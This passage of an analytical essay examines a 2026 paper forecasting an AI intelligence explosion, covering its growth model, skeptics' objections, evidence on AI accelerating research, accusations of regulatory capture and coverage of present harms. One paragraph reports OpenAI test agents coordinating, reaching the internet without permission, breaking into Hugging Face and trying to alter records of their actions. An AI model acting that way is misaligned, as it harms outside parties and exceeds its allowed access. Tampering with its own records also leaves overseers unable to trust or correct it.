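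Second, a lack of computing power or data could prevent an intelligence explosion. AI researchers, human or not, need computers to test their ideas. The warning's evidence on this comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Its limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't necessarily solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs by the same factor. An explosion is more plausible if small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody knows how far this goes. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the whole scenario could fail on this point.

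Data may be a smaller obstacle for AI research than for other fields. The supply of internet text is on course to fall behind demand after 2028, but in maths and coding, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Similar checks are possible in AI research but often not in biology.

The third friction is tasks that AI can't do. If people still have to do one essential step, their speed limits the whole process. Theoretical work that the authors cite shows that fast enough automation could in principle overcome this limit, but that work assumes automation of hardware research as well as software research. Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do.

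The fourth is slow processes. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Companies can repeatedly improve a finished model without retraining it, and they can make training more efficient, but the authors say it's unclear how much time these steps would save.

### What r measures

The paper's numbers concern only the first friction. They depend on the returns to research effort, or r, which compares how fast the AI workforce grows with how fast new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough for progress to accelerate. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

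In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is larger than β. The authors define r as λ/β, so this condition is the same as r > 1.

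Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β). In the simplest version, where λ = 1 and doubling the labour doubles the progress, this equals 2^(1−1/r). The table shows the result for four values of r. It uses the supplement's assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

| r | Pace after one doubling (today = 1) | Pace after nine doublings | Time for nine doublings |
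| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 7.4 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 19 | 1.3 years |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient in every row, but the pace of progress at the end ranges from a fifth of today's to 19 times today's. Small changes in r therefore matter a lot, and the estimates of r are imprecise. The 90% intervals for the three research areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

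The warning's headline result uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, instead of λ = 1. Each doubling therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times today's.

However, the estimate of "about 1.5 years" is much less secure than it sounds, because it relies on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most 1 in standard growth theory because researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as a friction. If λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 when r stays at its average of about 1.39, and there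 is no acceleration when β stays at 1.01.

Training time is another problem for the calculation. By the ninth doubling in the model, software efficiency doubles in about two weeks, far less time than a large training run takes today. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. A tenfold speed-up doesn't require the generation time to shrink that far, but it does require the workarounds for slow training to succeed.

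The paper acknowledges most of the model's other omissions. The model leaves out limits on computing power and data. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here. The estimates of r also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so they may include gains that came from bigger computers rather than better software.

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's co-authors, addressed part of this last problem in November in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so past progress might not continue without more computing power. Davidson agreed that this weakens the case, but thought the effect was small given how AI companies probably measure progress. He was guessing about the companies' methods,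 and he asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Some of the omitted factors would make the explosion faster. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, and the model counts a smarter researcher only as several ordinary ones. It also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a company of thousands.

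### What the skeptics object to

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, has made the most detailed case against an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which appeared the day before Axios reported on the paper, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that better AI would bring smaller and smaller speed-ups. He also argued that keeping up the pace would take exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet.

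Chan and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They list diminishing returns and computing power among the frictions, and they agree that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to start an explosion. They think newer systems are approaching that threshold, while Naam thinks it is far away. He also allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

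His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is more damaging to the paper. It compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI records come from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's research. Benchmark trends implied that the best AI of 1 September could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, succeeding four times out of five. The figure from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. When the same models were compared, the gap was 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

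That weakens the mid-2028 extrapolation, which uses the benchmark trend. How much depends on how fast real-world task lengths grow. If they also doubled every three months, a 33-fold gap would put them only about 15 months behind. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, but this is the best evidence that full automation will take longer than the authors suggest. It doesn't show what would happen after full automation.

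The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He called self-improvement a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He was writing about Anthropic and OpenAI, more than two weeks before the paper was in the news. His complaint about details doesn't apply to the paper, because Chan and colleagues give an equation, parameter estimates and a list of reasons why they might be wrong.

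Newport's other point does apply here. The model assumes that expert-level AI researchers already exist, and then mostly increases their number. Ord notes that models which define progress as efficiency describe a "labour explosion", and that there is still no real model of an intelligence explosion. But he regards the labour version as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

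Newport also interprets one accident differently from Chan and colleagues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Newport blames reckless experimenters and expects more "cyber mayhem", but not a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues see an early example of systems acting outside their limits, which would be harder to contain if AI were also building its successors. Both readings fit the facts, since people designed a bad test and the agents then did things that nobody had asked for. The attempt to alter the records matters most for the paper's argument, because human oversight of automated research would depend on such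 records.

Introducing Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith said that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he had become increasingly doubtful that the AI safety debate should centre on explosions. He objects to the paper's emphasis, not its mathematics, and his argument supports preparing for powerful AI in any case.

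But speed changes what governments can do. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each vaccine dose. There would be far more time for that if the same capabilities arrived over 15 years instead of two. Smith's objection works better as a reason to act without waiting for proof of an explosion.

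In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with the skeptics but says that none of their arguments is decisive. He thinks the best ones show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than believers expect, not that it will go in a different direction. He also notes that in 2022, skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved in July of that year.

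A disagreement about speed may be secondary to general worries about AI, but it is central to this paper because an intelligence explosion is by definition fast. If Williams's skeptics are right about speed, the paper's central scenario fails even though AI eventually becomes just as powerful. Williams adds that the skeptics could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. The scientists ask governments for much the same thing.

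### Patel's replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered comments on one of his earlier essays, but some of his replies are also relevant to Naam's and Newport's arguments.

One commenter, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argued that AI can speed up AI research without being good at most jobs, because it improves fastest where a computer can check the results, and AI research has many such checks. Progress in AI research would then improve AI in every field. He imagined a single year bringing as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

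Another commenter objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work, since an AI that optimizes for a bad one will learn to game it. Patel proposed several that he thinks would be hard to fake, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. He also paid for a study of public training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial examples. Human machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so AIs doing the same research might too.

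This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human experts in every subject must supply the data. It doesn't answer Naam's point about computing power, and it assumes that good scores mean real progress. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes that assumption in a note on Anthropic's automation figures. He observes that companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and its users have seen no clear improvement. People still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. He expects the same in research, and adds that scientists often recognise true progress only in retrospect. The paper includes a version of this objection in its hard-to-automate tasks, but Narayanan thinks such tasks will remain even after AI can do every task that people know how to describe.

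### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. That became harder to say in November, when the AI testing organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

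The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 80% figure is a guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 also has a good rival explanation, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's speed-up looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates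 an industry-wide acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed none.

Even if AI caused the whole speed-up at Anthropic, doubling the pace once is not an explosion, which requires each gain to produce a further gain without more people or computers. Anthropic's computing power was still growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a more alarming view. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and she reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r.

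The most dramatic-looking data are OpenAI's newly published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a two-part line to these figures, leaving out an internal model. They found that the logarithmic measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

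A sevenfold speedup on this measure doesn't mean research is going seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure misses, so the slow early period makes the recent one look more extraordinary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had trouble scaling up the first stage of training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

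Two broader indices of AI capability show no such break. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that models may differ in how well they use extra output to reach better answers, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss data give good reason to watch OpenAI closely but don't support a reliable estimate of r.

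Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, computers for experiments and computers for AI researchers, because nobody can estimate r well without those figures. Naam also wants more data from the companies and criticises Anthropic for its redactions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a regulator shouldn't see it.

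## Do the warnings serve the largest AI companies?

Some of the gravest warnings about AI come from people who sell it. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement of 2023, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. Many critics conclude that the warnings are good for business. They have three different things in mind, and evidence for one of them may not support the others:

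- Warnings advertise the product, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful.
- Warnings bring rules that only rich companies can afford, which keeps smaller competitors out.
- Warnings let companies write their own rules, because worried politicians turn to the people who seem to understand the danger.

The claim that costly rules help the largest AI companies depends on the cost being fixed. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue pays 50% and may have to close. The large company may gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on complying with the law. It would have no such advantage if every company had to pay 1% of revenue, or if the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

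### Who makes these accusations, and against whom?

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models, which gave critics a specific proposal to attack. The next month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrows the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economics of regulation. American Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software.

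Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. He particularly objected to licensing. Ng was talking about companies, but his objection also applies to the paper by Bengio and colleagues, who had just proposed that governments be ready to license exceptionally capable systems.

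LeCun, who was still at Meta, distinguished the executives from the scientists. In a post on X a few days after the 2023 paper appeared, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of attempting regulatory capture. He accused Hinton and Bengio only of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He and Ng then signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness, organised by Mozilla. The signatories, many of them open-source developers, accepted that open models carry risks but warned that hasty rules could concentrate power and hurt competition.

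In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI czar, made the same charge against Anthropic, accusing it of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Sacks left that post in March 2026 but still advises Trump. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Sacks replied that they were free to do so, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he accused the companies of wanting a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability.

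Trump argued almost the opposite. According to *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for* (Shalev, 2026), he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the danger as a hoax. It is hard to see how the same rules would both bankrupt the companies and give them a cartel.

In *Prospect*, Philip Ball criticizes technology companies' influence over ideas rather than laws. He argues that the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists ask these men how dangerous AI is and believe their answers. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he wrote that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. His examples are mostly company employees.

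None of this fits the 2023 roadmap well. Its authors listed universities and nonprofit institutes as their affiliations, and Hinton had left Google that spring. He replied to Ng on X that he had left to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies.

The 2026 paper is more open to this criticism. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close* that Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Her role brings the number of AI companies connected to the paper to four. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers have not committed to the proposals. But writing in a personal capacity doesn't remove a financial interest, especially for Clark, whose company plans to sell shares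 to the public.

The accusers have commercial interests too. Meta was giving its Llama models away when LeCun defended open research, Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of who benefits from them has to discount the accusation of capture for the same reason.

### Do warnings sell AI?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that the warnings do serve the largest AI companies. He compares the pause letter of March 2023 with the alarm of September 2026 and notes how much money AI had attracted in between. AI is extremely expensive, its business model is still speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio argues that investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily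 powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could wipe out humanity. He accepts that the risk may be real, but thinks warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

The writer Mark O'Connell similarly argues in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's demand for investment capital.

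Serazio's own research is evidence against this, at least for ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. The commercials present AI as useful for everyday tasks, such as organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters, not as a danger to civilisation. He could reply that the warnings are for investors, who don't choose shares based on such uses. Testing that would require finding out whether warnings raise the price investors will pay.

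The events of September 2026 suggest that the warnings can also lower it. Shalev reports that after the warnings spread, former senator Joe Manchin asked Trump to freeze every AI stock offering until Congress had passed a law. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, appeared together in Washington to demand curbs on AI. A company preparing to go public would not normally want that kind of publicity.

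Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is a better case for the critics. In April 2026, the company restricted access to a preview version because of its hacking ability. By July, Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, had reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype and that the company was presenting itself as more responsible than OpenAI and xAI. The warning about Mythos did work as an advertisement, since restricting a product can make it sound impressive, but it was also partly true. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better at finding them.

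The US government also put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. A model's frightening reputation may attract buyers, but it can also lead to restrictions that stop the company from selling to them.

### What have the companies lobbied for?

If large companies were using the warnings to burden their rivals, they would support strict laws that covered both large and small companies, and small companies would oppose those laws. If large companies wanted to write the rules themselves, they would praise regulation in general but try to rewrite or weaken each particular law. Three laws make it possible to compare these predictions with what companies did.

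| Law | Companies it covers | What companies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code instead; technology trade groups opposed it |
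| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Providers of general-purpose AI, with extra duties for the most powerful models | OpenAI lobbied to keep its models out of the high-risk category; the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding rules for foundation models |

The response to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the claim that large companies wanted expensive rules. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Most of the largest companies opposed it, as did the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and Ng and LeCun. Hinton and Bengio, two of the 2023 roadmap's leading authors, supported it, which put them at odds with most of the companies whose interests they supposedly served.

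When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he also reversed the usual complaint, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

The suspicion fits Anthropic better than the other companies. Anthropic asked California's lawmakers to drop a power for the attorney general to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened, and they did. According to GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, it later endorsed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. This comes close to letting companies write their own rules. But they must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law exempts most of the start-ups that Anthropic is accused of crushing.

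OpenAI's behaviour in Europe resembles the prediction about weakening particular laws. In 2023, Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. That June, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had privately told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final law didn't classify them that way. The European start-ups also wanted lighter rules, and for a time the French and German governments supported them.

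Industry influence in Washington has mostly worked against regulation. In May 2026, the White House was worried enough about Mythos to consider reviewing the most advanced models before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the planned 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up. Sacks has also endorsed an election campaign operation of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who want tougher AI rules. No comparable effort to impose costly rules on start-ups has come to light.

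This agrees with what AI policy experts told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how the industry might capture its regulators. The experts worried mainly that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, and academic capture, in which companies sway researchers through funding, jobs or access, in 10. The study records expert judgement and does not measure how often capture happens, but two of its findings should worry defenders of the roadmaps. If companies can set the agenda, they might steer politicians' attention towards future catastrophe and away from present harms, as ethicists suspect. Scientists can also depend on a company for funding or access without working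 for it.

The US refusal to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report is weak evidence against the claim that such warnings serve the largest AI companies. If the report were a tool of American AI companies, their government would have had a reason to support it. Some 30 countries and international organisations supported the report, including Britain, China and the EU. Bengio confirmed that the US commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

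But nobody outside the US government knows why it refused. It had already declared its opposition to all multilateral governance of AI at the UN, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and it was leaving other international agreements, so it might have refused whatever the report contained. The report's contents are better evidence of whether it serves the largest AI companies. It recommends no law that could favour anyone, and its independent experts had full discretion over the text (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

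### Would the scientists' rules keep small companies out?

Companies' lobbying shows what they want, but a rule can help them even if they fought it. So the effect of the roadmaps' proposals on competition also matters.

The 2023 paper's most expensive demand, that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, scales with the budget. A company with a budget of $3 billion would spend $1 billion, and one with $3 million would spend $1 million. Bengio and colleagues addressed this demand to large technology companies and public funders. Registration, incident reports, outside tests and safety cases are closer to fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies, but the paper would spare small, predictable models and academic research, so a start-up that builds an app for dentists would be little affected.

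The capture argument is most plausible for a newcomer trying to build a model as capable as the best, who would have to comply. But training such a model is already very expensive. Estimates for GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, start at $50 million, so the invented compliance cost of $5 million would add at most a tenth, and less for a newer model. Compliance would be an annoyance, but computing power would remain the main barrier. A licence could be a bigger obstacle than its cost, however, if the regulator takes years to grant it or relies on advice from companies that already have one.

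Exempting small companies weakens the capture argument, but it also makes the rules a little less effective against dangerous models. A threshold based on revenue protects competition, but a well-funded laboratory with no products and almost no revenue can still train a dangerous model. A threshold based on training costs catches that laboratory, but may miss a cheaper model that is just as dangerous. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047.

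Open-source developers have a stronger objection, which no threshold fully answers. Once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, they can't recall the copies or shut them down. SB 1047 originally required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. After protests, lawmakers limited this to copies under the developer's control. A government that followed the 2023 paper and wanted to halt a model with worrying capabilities would face the same problem, and might conclude that it had to stop developers from publishing weights. That would help companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but hurt some other very large companies, including Meta.

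Chan and colleagues direct most of their 2026 proposals at "frontier AI companies", the few that develop the most advanced systems. They suggest that governments place auditors inside these companies and require the companies to report whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Someone acting on behalf of an employer in this group would be unlikely to request either measure. They also suggest requiring AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no connection to the internet. This would be easier for a company that already owns its data centres than for one that rents computers by the hour.

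The proposed speed limit on AI capabilities could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its form. A cap on how much each company may improve per year would keep the leader ahead, while a ceiling on how capable any system may be would make the leader wait as others catch up. The same question applies to the limits that the companies themselves have proposed. Chan and colleagues' warning about government favouritism is also relevant to such limits.

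The paper has a weaker defence against the charge that companies write their own rules. Its authors include company staff, and its wording is softer than the 2023 paper's. Industry capture could explain the softer wording, but scientists also write this way when they describe their evidence as preliminary. The 2023 paper has a similar weakness, because it asks companies to set and publish their own if-then commitments until governments make rules.

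Sacks's complaint about liability, however, doesn't apply to the 2023 paper. Bengio and colleagues wanted legal liability as well as licences, so approval would not protect a company from lawsuits. Sacks also questions METR's independence. Whether or not he is right, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a good argument for auditors who answer to a government.

### Does it matter whether the fear is sincere?

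On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers tend to speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe.

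Other insiders supported him in posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company went public.

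*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The timing gives his claim some support. Amodei soon said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after the resignation he published his essay in favour of slowing down. But Coxon had also said that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and it would have been odd for the company to arrange that criticism shortly before selling shares. Amodei may simply have made use of an uncomfortable situation.

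People give up more by resigning than by posting on X, so departures such as Coxon's and Hinton's are better evidence of sincerity than Thomas's offer. Together, the statements make it hard to argue that the fear is only an act, but they don't show that it is justified. Ball thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

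Employees' sincerity also doesn't prove that their employers have pure motives. Andreessen's comparison allows for both sincerity and self-interest, since the bootleggers profited from Prohibition because the Baptists meant what they said. A company can employ hundreds of frightened researchers while its lobbyists ask for a law that suits its business.

In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may still kill everyone. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as sellers of smoke alarms do.

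A speaker's motive matters most when nobody else can check the claim. Much of the 2023 paper's case rests on published research, which anyone can examine regardless of who wrote it. The 2026 paper depends more on companies' own figures, including Anthropic's on automation and OpenAI's report that its systems routinely finish tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies benefit from appearing far ahead. Naam took far shorter task lengths from OpenAI's own records, which shows how much can depend on which internal figures a company emphasises. Compulsory reporting to a regulator, with penalties for false figures, would do more to settle the matter than further assurances of the companies' sincerity.

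## Do the roadmaps neglect the harm AI does now?

Ethicists made most of their case before the first roadmap appeared. The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about the dangers of large language models. Within days, the four published a statement against the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

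They linked the Future of Life Institute to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, and to visions of enhanced posthumans who colonise space. They also argued that describing software as a mind makes people trust it too readily and hides who is to blame for its faults, when accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarised their demand that regulation focus on transparency, accountability and ending exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

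Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, objected to the idea that companies should pause to assess the risks themselves. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), it called instead for enforceable rules based on people's rights. That July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who later advised on the International AI Safety Reports, criticized AI safety research itself in *AI safety on whose terms?* They observed that large companies were reportedly investing in this research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and argued that its technical agenda could not answer the critical questions.

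These texts contain four different complaints:

- Influential people worry about imagined future machines when they should be dealing with discrimination, exploitation and surveillance.
- Talk of AI as an agent with its own aims lets the people who build and sell it avoid responsibility.
- Safety researchers look for faults in the machine, although much harm comes from the way institutions use it.
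- The people whom AI harms have little say in what counts as a risk.

### Which present harms do the roadmaps cover?

The complaint about priorities is the easiest to check, and the answer differs a great deal from one roadmap to another.

| Roadmap | Present harms named | Space | Recommendations about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Science* paper, 2024, by Bengio and colleagues | Discrimination, misinformation | One paragraph and one of nine research areas | Research on reducing bias; liability for frontier developers |
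| Safety report, 2025, by Bengio | Fake content, bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright violations | About 34 of 95 pages on risks | None, because it recommends no policies |
| Safety report, 2026, by Bengio and colleagues | Fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, loneliness among some users of AI companions | Includes 12 of 51 pages on fake content, crime and cyberattacks | None, for the same reason |
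| Singapore Consensus, 2025, by Song and colleagues | Deepfakes and effects on work, inequality, privacy and mental health | Includes a subsection on field tests | Studies of these effects in real use |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026, by Bengio and colleagues | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, suicides involving chatbots | Includes two of seven policy areas | Data filters, detection tools, trials of mental-health effects |
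| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026, by Chan and colleagues | Hacking by AI agents | A few sentences | Incident reports; help for citizens who contest harmful uses |

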